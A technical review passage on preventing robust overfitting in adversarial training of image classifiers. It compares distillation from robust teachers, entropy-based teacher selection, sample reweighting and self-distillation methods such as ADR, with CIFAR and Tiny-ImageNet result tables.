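Label noise should also do less harm in a larger data set, because errors on similar images partly cancel. This would explain why 500,000 extra images stopped Rebuffi and colleagues' raw network from overfitting, a result the stability bound does not predict. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) also starts from the view that hard labels are noisy because they ignore the shift an attack causes.

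### Setting the temperature and the mixing weight

If the hard labels are wrong, training needs better ones, which Dong and colleagues take from a robust teacher's predictions. A robust network cannot change its predictions sharply between similar images, so it gives them roughly the average of their hard labels, which estimates the true class probabilities. They prove a version of this under smoothness assumptions, but warn that the estimate may be poor if the teacher is not well regularised.

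Their training target blends the teacher's prediction r, at temperature T, with the hard label y:

λ · r(x′; T) + (1 − λ) · y

Their proof shows that when the teacher classifies an attacked image correctly, some temperature brings the teacher's prediction at least as close to the true probabilities as the hard label is. When the teacher gets the image wrong, a suitable λ moves the target closer to the true probabilities by restoring some probability to the assigned label.

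The best T and λ differ between images, but the rule chooses one pair for the whole data set. It looks for the blend that best predicts the labels of attacked validation images. Using the validation labels in the blend would give away the answer, since λ = 0 would always predict them perfectly. Dong and colleagues therefore replace y with the prediction s of an overfitted network, typically the final checkpoint of a long adversarial training run:

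min over T, λ of the mean of −log [ λ · r(x′; T) + (1 − λ) · s(x′; T) ]ᵧ

The subscript means the probability given to the validation image's label. The search needs only one set of predictions from each network, so it adds almost no computation.

This rule relies on the validation labels of the clean images. According to Dong and colleagues, such labels are noisy once an attack has changed the image, so the rule cannot recover the true probabilities. It measures how well the teacher predicts the original labels of unseen attacked images. The rule could work equally well if attacks never changed what an image shows, so its success is better evidence for tuning the soft labels than for the theory of label noise.

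The success itself is clear. These are the AutoAttack results of Dong and colleagues with a robust teacher, no standard teacher and no averaging:

| Data | Plain PGD, best and last | T = 2, λ = 0.5, best and last | Automatic T and λ | Automatic, best and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35%, 41.42% | 48.76%, 46.33% | 1.47, 0.80 | 49.05%, 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79%, 19.75% | 25.77%, 23.58% | 1.53, 0.83 | 26.36%, 26.24% |
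| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20%, 15.40% | 17.86%, 17.18% | 1.23, 0.85 | 18.29%, 18.39% |

Tuning adds only 0.3 to 0.6 points at the best checkpoint. It mainly reduces the decline, which shrinks from around 2 points to at most 0.25 on the two CIFAR sets and disappears on Tiny-ImageNet. The same happened on a larger network, WRN-34-10, where final accuracy rose from 51.0% with fixed settings to 53.7% with automatic ones.

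The change in λ probably matters more than the change in temperature. Suppose an attack makes the teacher mistake a cat for a dog:

| Target | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher's prediction | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Blend with λ = 0.5 | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| Blend with λ = 0.8 | 44% | 48% | 8% |

The blend gives another class a higher probability than the assigned label whenever the teacher favors that class by more than (1 − λ)/λ. This threshold is 25 percentage points for λ = 0.8 and 100 points for λ = 0.5. The teacher's gap can't exceed 100 points, so with λ = 0.5 the student must still learn to give every attacked training image its assigned label, however badly the label fits. With λ = 0.8, it doesn't have to learn the labels that fit worst. This inference from the formula would explain why soft labels with λ = 0.5 only slow the overfitting.

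λ = 0.8 is a good starting point. Across the data sets, architectures and training losses that Dong and colleagues tried, the automatic values of λ ranged only from 0.78 to 0.85, while those of T ranged from 1.12 to 2.18. Maroto and colleagues independently found, in an experiment without a temperature, that 0.8 worked better than relying on the teacher alone.

Temperatures from different papers are not always comparable. Dong and colleagues soften only the teacher's prediction, so the student learns to be less confident than the teacher. In Hinton and colleagues' original form of distillation, the temperature also softens the student's prediction during training, so the student can match the teacher and be just as confident at test time, when T returns to 1.

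### Does distillation need averaging and a standard teacher?

According to Dong and colleagues, Chen and colleagues show that both SWA and a standard teacher are essential for preventing robust overfitting. Dong and colleagues disagree, because a robust teacher alone was enough once they had tuned T and λ. They also argue that the full method depends on a fortunate choice of SWA settings. The table gives their AutoAttack results for the full method, which includes both teachers:

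| Data | Average | T and λ | Best | Last | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SWA from epoch 80 | 2, 0.5 | 49.98% | 49.89% | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | SWA from epoch 80 | Automatic | 50.03% | 50.05% | −0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | EMA from epoch 80, τ = 0.999 | 2, 0.5 | 49.00% | 48.04% | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | EMA from epoch 80, τ = 0.999 | Automatic | 49.35% | 49.25% | 0.10 |
| SVHN | SWA from epoch 40 | 2, 0.5 | 47.88% | 46.46% | 1.42 |
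| SVHN | SWA from epoch 40 | Automatic | 50.58% | 50.09% | 0.49 |

On CIFAR-10, tuned distillation prevents robust overfitting without weight averaging or the standard teacher. But its final robust accuracy is 48.80%, 1.1 points below that of the full method with its original settings, and its clean accuracy is 84.5%, against 85.5% for the full method. Averaging and the standard teacher are therefore still useful for accuracy, though the experiments do not show which of them accounts for the difference.

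The failure under other SWA settings is real but small, a loss of about 1 point compared with nearly 6 in plain training. A simple explanation is that Dong and colleagues took τ = 0.999 from Rebuffi and colleagues without converting it to their own smaller batch size, which left the average with a memory of only 2.6 epochs. The average therefore consists almost entirely of recent, overfitted weights, whereas SWA keeps all the snapshots since epoch 80. Starting the EMA at epoch 0 instead changed every result by 0.03 points or less, as expected when early weights fade from the average so quickly.

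The runs with this short average therefore provide little evidence about how averaging performs when done well. They do show that the choice of average matters less with tuned soft labels, because the raw network overfits less.

The case for tuning is strongest on SVHN. With the original settings, the full method's best checkpoint only matches plain PGD training's best, at 47.83%. Automatic settings add 2.7 points at the best checkpoint and 3.6 at the final one. Dong and colleagues list the same values of T and λ for SVHN as for CIFAR-100, possibly because of a copying error, so it is safer to rerun the search than to reuse them.

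Distillation can also help when averaging and extra data have already prevented most of the overfitting. Maroto and colleagues trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet using weight averaging, generated images and Cutout, then used it as the teacher for an identical network trained in the same way. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 58.18% to 61.23%, and clean accuracy from 87.8% to 88.4%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose by 1.1 points. Part of the 3-point gain on CIFAR-10 may come from a weak teacher, because Gowal and colleagues reached 60.73% without distillation, using a similar network and a million generated images.

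### The cost of the teachers

The number of passes through the network roughly measures training compute. Each PGD step adds as many passes as an ordinary training step takes, so ten-step PGD training needs about 11 times as much compute as ordinary training. Maroto and colleagues count the same way and give a factor of 8 for seven steps, while Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, describe the increase as an order of magnitude.

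The student also needs a prediction from each teacher at every step. A forward pass takes about a third as long as a forward and a backward pass together, so two teachers add about 0.7. If every network trains for the same number of epochs, the totals are:

| Training | Standard teacher | Robust teacher | Student | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | – | – | 11 | 11 |
| PGD training with averaging | – | – | 11.1 | 11.1 |
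| Robust teacher only | – | 11 | 11.3 | 22.3 |
| Both teachers and SWA | 1 | 11 | 11.8 | 23.8 |

The full method roughly doubles the computation needed for training, and nearly all of the increase comes from the robust teacher. Leaving out the standard teacher and SWA, as the results of Dong and colleagues might suggest, saves only about 6%, so both are usually worth keeping when there is enough computation to train a robust teacher. If there is only enough for one adversarial run, averaging is the better choice.

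The robust teacher can be trained without a full run, because its best checkpoint usually comes soon after the first drop in the learning rate. Under the schedule of Dong and colleagues, stopping there takes a little over half the compute. However, their automatic rule also needs an overfitted network, which normally means finishing the run. Fixing λ at 0.8 and trying a few temperatures instead avoids this. One teacher can also be reused for many students across a series of experiments. Building the teacher from the student's own weights during training avoids the separate run altogether.

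## Choosing a teacher that does not pass on its overfitting

The checkpoint from any epoch of an adversarial training run could serve as the teacher, and Lee and Chung tested how much the choice matters. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD for 200 epochs and used two checkpoints from that run as teachers, the one with the best robust test accuracy (usually from epochs 100 to 120) and the last one. They trained new ResNet-18 students on each teacher's soft labels. The best checkpoint reduced the students' robust overfitting, and the last one made it worse. They show these results as training curves and don't give the accuracies as numbers. The two teachers differ only in how long they trained, so the extra epochs must account for the difference.

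By the last epoch, the network has fitted most of its attacked training images so closely that its soft labels are almost hard labels. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to excessive memorisation of hard labels.

*Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) had already reported that the teacher's number of epochs strongly affects the student, in a simpler kind of distillation that uses only clean images. The chosen teacher came from epoch 40. With a teacher from epoch 100, students that matched the teacher's logits did 25 points better than students that matched its probabilities, probably because a confident network's logits still show differences between the wrong classes that almost vanish in its probabilities.

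These results support the usual practice of choosing the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy when the teacher comes from one's own earlier run. Choosing among other people's released networks is harder, because their robust accuracy is a poor guide.

### More robust teachers, weaker students

Lee and Chung credit *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) with discovering robust saturation, in which a stronger teacher improves the student up to a point and then makes it worse. The usual explanation was a capacity gap, meaning that a small student cannot imitate a much larger teacher.

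Lee and Chung examined this in an earlier paper, *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, using 15 public networks as teachers for a ResNet-18. Three of the four teachers below come from recipes described earlier. Chen and Lee trained the other with low-temperature distillation. Robust accuracies are measured under AutoAttack, and the best-to-last gap is measured under 20-step PGD.

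| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Student's best-to-last gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Lee, WRN-34-10 | 56.9% | 52.2% | 0.15 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 64.2% | 50.9% | 0.20 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-94-16 | 73.7% | 44.1% | 5.44 |
| Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 63.4% | 41.1% | 7.01 |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. The students of the last two teachers did worse than a ResNet-18 trained using TRADES without a teacher, which reached 46.5%.

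### Images that a network cannot learn robustly

Lee and Chung trace the problem to certain training images. They trained 60 networks of the same architecture, using six methods with ten seeds each, and took each network at its peak robust accuracy. They attacked the training images with PGD-10 and called an image robustly unlearnable for that architecture if all 60 networks misclassified it. The table gives the number of such images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and the number that all ten seeds misclassified under each of two methods.

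| Architecture | PGD training | Distillation from Chen and Lee's network | All six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 13,898 | 11,926 | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 8,360 | 10,464 | 5,217 |
| WRN-28-10 | 2,816 | 9,744 | 1,697 |

Lee and Chung conclude that larger networks can represent robust features that smaller ones cannot. But a large network can also classify a training image correctly by memorising it. In the middle column, where the teacher puts little pressure on the student to fit hard images, the count barely falls with size, which makes memorisation a real possibility. The student might also be copying its teacher's uncertainty. Testing the larger networks on hard images left out of their training would help settle the question.

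Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, using the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images, though they did not compare network sizes. Networks trained with these images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them, while networks trained without them scored 0%. On the 5,000 easiest images, networks reached substantial accuracy even without training on them. So adversarial training fits the hardest images only by memorising them.

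The labels of the unlearnable images hardly matter for robustness either. Lee and Chung shuffled them and trained a ResNet-18 with PGD. The network still fitted almost all of the shuffled labels, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it had with the correct ones. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images badly damaged the network. Unlike the label-noise account, this explanation does not depend on the original labels being wrong.

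Training on hard images still improves clean accuracy. When Lee, Lee and colleagues removed the 10,000 hardest images, robust accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing more than about a fifth of the training set lowered robust accuracy too. So they recommend keeping the hard images and smoothing each label in proportion to the image's difficulty, a method that needs no teacher.

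In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) had earlier linked the late decline to hard images. A ResNet-18 trained on only the 10,000 easiest images showed no decline, while one trained on the 10,000 hardest overfitted severely. They also found that an image's difficulty relative to the others barely depends on the architecture. This is compatible with Lee and Chung's counts, because a larger network could learn more of the images without changing their order of difficulty.

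### How a confident teacher makes the student memorise noise

Lee and Chung study the mechanism in a two-layer network that sorts artificial images into two classes. Each image has several patches, one containing a signal whose sign gives the label and the rest containing random noise. In most images the signal lies along a direction u, which the student can detect. In a few it lies along another direction, v, which the student can't detect because its weights have no component in that direction.

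Both teachers classify the u images correctly and confidently. On the v images, the good teacher gives each class a probability of 50%, while the bad teacher detects v and gives the right class a probability close to 100%. The bad teacher is bad only for this student, and may well be the more robust network.

As in any distillation at T = 1, the gradient on the student's score for a class is the student's probability minus the teacher's. On a v image, the student initially gives the true class a probability of 50%. The good teacher also gives it 50%, so the gradient is zero and the student learns nothing from the image. The bad teacher gives it close to 100%, so the gradient is about −0.5 and each update pushes the score up. Because the student cannot use the signal, it raises the score by fitting the noise patches in that particular image.

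By the theorem, the student learns the useful direction u from either teacher with high probability. With the good teacher, the student's response to noise stays as small as it was at the start, and its robust test error goes to zero. With the bad teacher, the student memorises the noise of at least one v image, and its robust test error is at least about one half, no better than guessing. Training on hard labels fails in the same way. An attacker can exploit the memorised noise by slightly changing every entry of the noise patches, because in a high-dimensional image these changes add up to more than the signal.

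Real networks show a similar pattern. Between the best and last checkpoints of PGD training, a ResNet-18 lost its robustness on 10.2% of the test images and gained it on 3.3%. The last checkpoint still correctly classified more than 95% of the images on which it had lost robustness when they were not attacked, so it had kept the signal but no longer had enough margin to withstand the attack.

Several assumptions limit the theorem:

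- The student's blindness to v is built in. The theorem does not show that a small network trained on photographs would have such a blind spot.
- The number of v images lies between a constant and a multiple of log d, where d is the number of entries in a patch. That allows only a handful, whereas about a tenth of CIFAR-10 is unlearnable for a ResNet-18.
- d must exceed the square of the number of training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images of 3,072 values each.
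- The training attack changes only the signal patch, but the test attack can change everything. The student therefore never trains against the attack that defeats it.
- The error guarantees cover only test images with the u signal.

The dimension requirement is probably stricter than necessary. Lee and Chung simulated the model with 200 images and patches of 100 entries, far below the required size, and still saw the predicted difference between teachers. They also varied the share of unlearnable images in subsets of CIFAR-10 from 0% to 20%. As the share rose, robust overfitting got worse under PGD training and under distillation from Gowal and colleagues' network. With Chen and Lee's network as the teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%.

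### Ranking candidate teachers by entropy

The theory suggests choosing a teacher that is uncertain about the images the student cannot learn. Lee and Chung measure this uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p_c · ln p_c

The sum runs over the classes, and p_c is the probability the teacher gives to class c. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a reference network with PGD, preferably with the student's architecture, and keep the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy.
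2. Attack the training images with PGD-10 and collect those the reference network misclassifies.
3. Run each candidate teacher on the attacked versions of these images.
4. Calculate the entropy of every prediction and take the average for each teacher.
5. Choose the teacher with the highest average.

Lee and Chung compute the attack in step 3 on the student. Before the student exists, the reference network can take its place. Attacking each teacher separately would test the teacher on different images from those the student will train on, which are made to fool the student.

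Suppose a confident teacher gives one class 99% and splits the remaining 1% equally among the other nine. Its entropy is

−0.99 · ln 0.99 − 0.01 · ln( 0.01 / 9 ) = 0.010 + 0.068 = 0.078

An uncertain teacher that gives one class 45% and splits the other 55% equally has an entropy of

−0.45 · ln 0.45 − 0.55 · ln( 0.55 / 9 ) = 0.359 + 1.537 = 1.896

The maximum entropy for ten classes is ln 10, or 2.303. If a student gives the favoured class 20%, the gradient pushes that class's logit up with a strength of 0.79 under the confident teacher and 0.25 under the uncertain one. A hard label would give a strength of 0.80, almost the same as the confident teacher.

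High entropy is useful only in a teacher that is already robust. A network that gave every class 10% on every image would have the highest possible entropy, but a student would learn nothing useful from it. Lee and Chung avoid such teachers by considering only those that are more robust than the student could become through PGD or TRADES alone.

The ranking adds little computation for someone who already has a PGD baseline. It requires one attack on the training set, which takes about as much work as an epoch of PGD training, and one forward pass per teacher over the collected images. Trying out the teachers instead would take a full distillation run for each one.

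### Five distillation methods with two teachers

Lee and Chung compared a low-entropy teacher, averaging 0.059 on the unlearnable images, with a high-entropy one, averaging 1.882. They used each to train ResNet-18 students with five distillation methods:

- ARD trains the student's prediction on the attacked image to match the teacher's prediction on the clean one.
- IAD does the same, but relies more on the student's own clean prediction when the teacher gives the true class a low probability under attack.
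- RSLAD, the method of Zi and colleagues, replaces the true label with the teacher's soft label everywhere, including in the attack.
- AdaAD compares the two networks on the same attacked image and chooses the attack that makes them differ most.
- IGDM adds a term that makes the student's output change under attack in the same way as the teacher's.

These are the students' AutoAttack accuracies at the end of training and their best-to-last gaps:

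| Method | Low-entropy teacher | Gap (points) | High-entropy teacher | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 8.04 | 49.62% | 0.40 |
| IAD | 40.49% | 7.62 | 48.66% | 0.71 |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 7.42 | 49.86% | 0.31 |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 8.03 | 52.08% | 0.50 |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 5.06 | 52.73% | 0.71 |
| Average | 40.68% | 7.23 | 50.59% | 0.53 |

Changing the teacher makes a difference of 9.9 points on average, about twice the spread between the best and worst methods with either teacher. Clean accuracy is almost the same, 84.3% with the low-entropy teacher and 85.1% with the high-entropy one.

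Early stopping would reduce the difference. Under PGD with 20 steps, the students average 42.5% and 55.0% accuracy at the end of training. Adding back the gaps between peak and final accuracy, assuming they refer to the same attack, gives peaks of about 49.7% and 55.5%. With early stopping, the better teacher would therefore raise accuracy by about 6 points instead of 12.5.

### Confidence, size or training data?

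The two teachers differ in more than entropy, so this comparison alone cannot show that entropy caused the difference in results. The low-entropy teacher is a WRN-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained on 100 million generated images. The high-entropy teacher is Chen and Lee's WRN-34-20, a smaller network trained by a different method.

Lee and Chung therefore calculated the entropy of 19 public networks on the unlearnable images and trained a student from each network. The teacher's entropy correlated with the student's robust accuracy at above 0.9, whether the reference network was trained with PGD or TRADES. The teacher's own robust accuracy did not predict the student's.

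Size alone is unlikely to be responsible for a correlation across so many networks. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* allows a closer check, because several of its teachers share an architecture. Averaged over six distillation methods, student accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 41.8% to 48.5% across four WRN-28-10 teachers. A capacity gap cannot explain why a teacher of about the student's own size, which Gowal and colleagues had trained on 100 million generated images, produced students averaging only 46.7%.

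Size still matters when the training recipe stays the same. Three groups contributed networks of two sizes, and in each case the larger teacher produced the weaker students:

| Source of the teachers | Smaller teacher, students' average | Larger teacher, students' average |
|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | ResNet-18 variant, 46.7% | WRN-28-10, 42.1% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-82-8, 46.5% | WRN-94-16, 43.2% |
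| Chen and Lee | WRN-34-10, 51.9% | WRN-34-20, 50.3% |

This would fit the entropy explanation if larger networks are more confident on hard images. It also means size and confidence are partly confounded in the wider correlation. The effect of training data is harder to isolate, because the networks come from different groups that changed several things at once.

Experiments that keep the teacher fixed and change something else provide better evidence. In one, Lee and Chung blended increasing amounts of the true label into the predictions of Rebuffi and colleagues' network, which made its soft labels more confident without changing its size or training data. The students' robust overfitting increased, as did the disagreement between students trained on different halves of the data. Because the blending affected every image, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the unlearnable ones.

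Another experiment varied the attack limit, which changes how many images are unlearnable. The table shows the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 students, with each teacher's entropy in brackets:

| Limit | Unlearnable images | Chen and Lee (1.91) | Rebuffi and colleagues (1.58) | Bartoldson and colleagues (0.87) | Gowal and colleagues (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.2% | 81.4% | 79.9% | 79.5% |
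| 4/255 | 642 | 72.0% | 71.1% | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.5% | 53.5% | 44.4% | 41.9% |

The choice of teacher makes a difference of only 2 points when almost no images are unlearnable, but nearly 14 at the usual limit, where the students rank in the order of their teachers' entropy. This supports the proposed mechanism, although a weaker attack also makes robust training easier in other ways. Raising the temperature of a confident teacher on the unlearnable images alone would test the mechanism more directly.

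### Reweighting the images when the teacher is fixed

For cases where only one teacher is available, *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* proposes SAAD, which gives less weight to images on which the teacher is confident. It does so because attacks on the student often leave a confident teacher's prediction almost unchanged. Lee and Chung call an attacked image transferable if the teacher's prediction on it is closer to its prediction under a direct attack than to its prediction on the clean image. With Chen and Lee's WRN-34-10 as the teacher, 98% of the training images were transferable, but only 15% were with the WRN-28-10 of Gowal and colleagues.

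Checking this directly would require an extra attack on the teacher for every image, so SAAD uses the teacher's entropy as a substitute. Its loss is

mean over i of H( teacher's prediction on x′ᵢ ) · Dᵢ

where x′ᵢ is the attacked image and Dᵢ is its usual distillation loss, here AdaAD with the IGDM term. In the entropy example above, the confident prediction would get about 4% of the weight of the uncertain one. A variant, SAAD-C, adds a second loss that trains the student to match the teacher on clean images, mainly those with low entropy under attack. This recovers some clean accuracy.

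SAAD also averages the student's weights with SWA from epoch 95, which the standard versions of the competing methods do not. An additional experiment gave them averaging too. These are results for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Teacher | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | None | 82.7% | 46.5% |
| IGDM | Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 85.7% | 44.8% |
| IGDM with averaging | Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 86.1% | 48.2% |
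| SAAD | Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 83.7% | 50.4% |
| SAAD-C | Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 86.4% | 49.7% |
| IGDM | Chen and Lee, WRN-34-20 | 85.3% | 52.6% |
| SAAD | Chen and Lee, WRN-34-20 | 85.8% | 52.7% |

With the confident teacher, SAAD beats ordinary IGDM, which doesn't average weights, by 5.6 points. Averaging accounts for 3.4 of those points, and the other 2.2 come from the weighting and a faster attack that SAAD uses during training. SAAD also beat ordinary IGDM by 2.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on Tiny-ImageNet, and averaging may account for much of those leads too.

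Choosing a better teacher helps more than reweighting the images. IGDM with Chen and Lee's network as the teacher beats SAAD with the confident teacher by 2.2 points, even without averaging, and SAAD adds almost nothing once the teacher is suitable. SAAD's 50.4% is also no better than the 50.5% that Pan and Yao measured for a ResNet-18 trained with PGD and averaging but no teacher. The two results come from different code and settings, but that simpler baseline is worth running before trying SAAD.

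The weighting adds almost no computation to methods that already run the teacher on attacked images. The underlying method is more demanding. On the same graphics card, 200 epochs would take about 11 hours with ARD, 41 with SAAD and 171 with IGDM. SAAD needs about 26 GB of memory, compared with less than 5 GB for ARD, because it computes gradients through the teacher.

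## Distilling from the running average during training

A running average of the student's weights is itself a network, so it can act as the teacher in the same training run. This avoids having to train a teacher beforehand or choose an existing one. At each step, the averaged network predicts the classes of the current images, the student trains on those predictions, and the student's new weights shift the average slightly. The method comes from semi-supervised learning, where most images have no label, and is called Mean Teacher there.

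Distilling from the running average takes much less computation than training separate teachers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, timed Chen and colleagues' two-teacher method at 290 seconds per epoch on a ResNet-18 variant, including the training of both teachers. Plain PGD training took 132 seconds, and their own method, which uses the running average as its teacher, took 136.

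### How ADR makes its labels

Annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR) replaces the hard label with a blend of the true label and the averaged network's prediction. Wu, Wang and Chen introduced it in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*. Each training step has six parts:

1. Run the clean images through the averaged network and soften its predictions with a temperature T. Call the result q.
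2. Set the teacher's share λᵢ for each image, lowering it where the averaged network is wrong.
3. Mix the prediction with the true label y to get the target, λᵢ·q + (1 − λᵢ)·y.
4. Run PGD on the raw network, using this target in place of the true label.
5. Update the raw weights to lower the cross-entropy between the prediction on the attacked image and the target.
6. Update the EMA.

The clean image and its attacked version share a target. Wu, Wang and Chen justify this by observing that a robust network's predictions changed much less under attack than an ordinary network's, even when the attack succeeded.

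The share and the temperature follow cosine curves over the run, so the student relies on the teacher more as the teacher improves:

| Data | Teacher's share λ, start and end | Temperature T, start and end |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.70, 0.95 | 2.5, 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.70, 0.95 | 1.5, 1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.50, 0.90 | 2, 1.5 |

At the first step, the averaged network is random and assigns each CIFAR-10 class a probability of about 10%. The target then assigns about 37% to the true class and 7% to every other class, which is heavy label smoothing. The target reflects which classes resemble each other only as the network learns.

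The teacher is a very recent copy of the student. Wu, Wang and Chen took τ = 0.995 from Gowal and colleagues and used it with batches of 128 without adjusting it for the batch size, so the average has a memory of only 200 steps, or half an epoch.

ADR adds one forward pass per step. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 83 seconds instead of 81 with a ResNet-18, and 610 instead of 575 with a WRN-34-10.

### Keeping the true class on top

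As in Dong, Liu and Shang's blend, a wrong class gets a higher target probability than the true class when the teacher's probability for the wrong class exceeds its probability for the true class by more than (1 − λ)/λ. If the averaged network gives the true class a probability of 0.3 and a wrong class 0.6, λ must be below 1/1.3, or about 0.77, to keep the true class ahead in the target.

ADR's starting share of 0.7 meets this condition, but its final share of 0.95 would give the true class 0.335 and the wrong one 0.57. ADR therefore subtracts the teacher's error from the share:

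λᵢ = λ − (q_top − q_true), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here q_top is the teacher's highest class probability. When the teacher's top class is correct, the difference is zero and the share stays at λ. In the example, λᵢ is 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65, and the target assigns 0.545 to the true class and 0.39 to the wrong class.

The rule works for every image. If the teacher favours the wrong class by g, the true class leads that class in the target by

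1 − λᵢ·(1 + g) = (1 − λ)·(1 + g) + g²

which is positive whenever λ is below 1. If the limit sets λᵢ to 0, the target is simply the hard label.

The formula also has a drawback, because it makes the label harder as the teacher's mistake gets worse. With λ = 0.95, the true class leads by 6.5 points when g is 0.1, by 15.5 points when g is 0.3 and by 44 points when g is 0.6. Dong, Liu and Shang's tuned distillation does the opposite: with a share of 0.8, the teacher's prediction can override labels that fit badly. Lee and Chung's theory also suggests that the student memorises because of confident labels on images it cannot learn. ADR may therefore still encourage some memorisation of the hardest images, which would fit the decline that remains in its results.

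### What ADR gains

On its own, ADR raises robust accuracy at the best checkpoint and roughly halves the later decline. With a ResNet-18 and PGD training, the drop in AutoAttack accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last shrank from 5.6 to 3.2 points on CIFAR-10, from 5.3 to 2.6 on CIFAR-100 and from 2.2 to 0.6 on Tiny-ImageNet.

Wu, Wang and Chen also combined ADR with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). Before each update, AWP shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss and computes the gradient there, which favours flat regions. It adds about 13% to the training time. These are AutoAttack accuracies at the best checkpoint, where "averaging" means testing the EMA instead of the raw weights:

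| Data and network | Plain PGD | Averaging | ADR | Averaging, ADR | Averaging, AWP | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.81% | 49.93% | 50.38% | 50.85% | 50.72% | 51.18% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.95% | 26.27% | 26.87% | 27.51% | 27.36% | 28.50% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 18.06% | 19.30% | 19.46% | 20.23% | 19.58% | 20.12% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 52.12% | 53.97% | 53.25% | 54.10% | 55.01% | 55.26% |
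| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 28.45% | 30.22% | 29.35% | 30.46% | 30.73% | 31.60% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WRN-34-10 | 20.76% | 22.77% | 21.85% | 23.01% | 23.22% | 23.33% |

The first four columns of results separate the effect of ADR's labels from the effect of testing the averaged weights. On raw weights, the labels add 0.9 to 1.9 points. On averaged weights, they add 0.9 to 1.2 points with the ResNet-18 but only 0.1 to 0.2 with the WRN-34-10, which is within the variation between seeds. Someone who already averages a large network has little reason to expect a gain from ADR, at least with these settings. Wu, Wang and Chen reused the λ and T they had chosen for the ResNet-18, so tuning them for the larger network might help.

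Testing the averaged weights adds 1.1 to 2.0 points with hard labels and 0.5 to 1.2 with ADR. The gain from averaging overlaps with the gain from ADR's labels, and the difference between averaged ADR and plain PGD training includes both. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, that difference is 2.0 points, of which averaging with hard labels accounts for 1.1.

Adding ADR to averaging and AWP gains 0.1 to 1.1 points, again with the smallest gains mostly on the larger network. On CIFAR-100, Wu, Wang and Chen list ADR at 28.50% and RSLAD, a method with a separately trained teacher, at 26.70%. This comparison overstates ADR's advantage because the ADR figure includes averaging and AWP. ADR alone reached 26.87%, about the same as RSLAD, which is still useful because ADR doesn't need a separate teacher.

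The improvement from the labels is consistent across random seeds. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD with 100 steps averaged 52.6% without ADR and 54.9% with it, with standard deviations below 0.2 points. The gain under AutoAttack was smaller, at 1.6 points in the single pair of runs above.

### Three related methods

Other methods also build the teacher during the run, but they average different things and use the result differently:

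| Method | What it averages | Images the teacher predicts | Use of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | Weights | Clean | Replaces most of the hard label |
| Averaged predictions | Each image's past predictions | Clean | Penalty added to the hard-label loss |
| Self-guided label refinement | Past predictions | Clean and attacked | Replaces part of the hard label |
| ReBAT | Weights | Attacked | Penalty added to the hard-label loss |

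Dong, Xu and colleagues proposed averaged predictions for adversarial training in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. Once per epoch, the program updates a stored prediction p for each training image x:

p ← 0.9·p + 0.1·f(x)

The loss on the attacked image x′ is then

L( f(x′), y ) + w · ‖ f(x′) − p̂ ‖²

where p̂ is p rescaled to sum to 1, and the weight w rises gradually to 30. The average has a memory of ten epochs, twenty times as long as ADR's. It needs one stored number per class for every image. That is half a million numbers for CIFAR-10, but more than a billion for ImageNet, with its 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes.

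*Soften to Defend* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes self-guided label refinement. The method mixes the network's predictions on the clean and attacked images, keeps a running average of the mixture, and blends that average with the hard label. The student trains on this blend alone, without a separate penalty.

Wang and colleagues' method, ReBAT, trains the raw network to agree with the averaged one on the attacked image:

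L( f(x′), y ) + λ · KL( f(x′) ‖ f̄(x′) )

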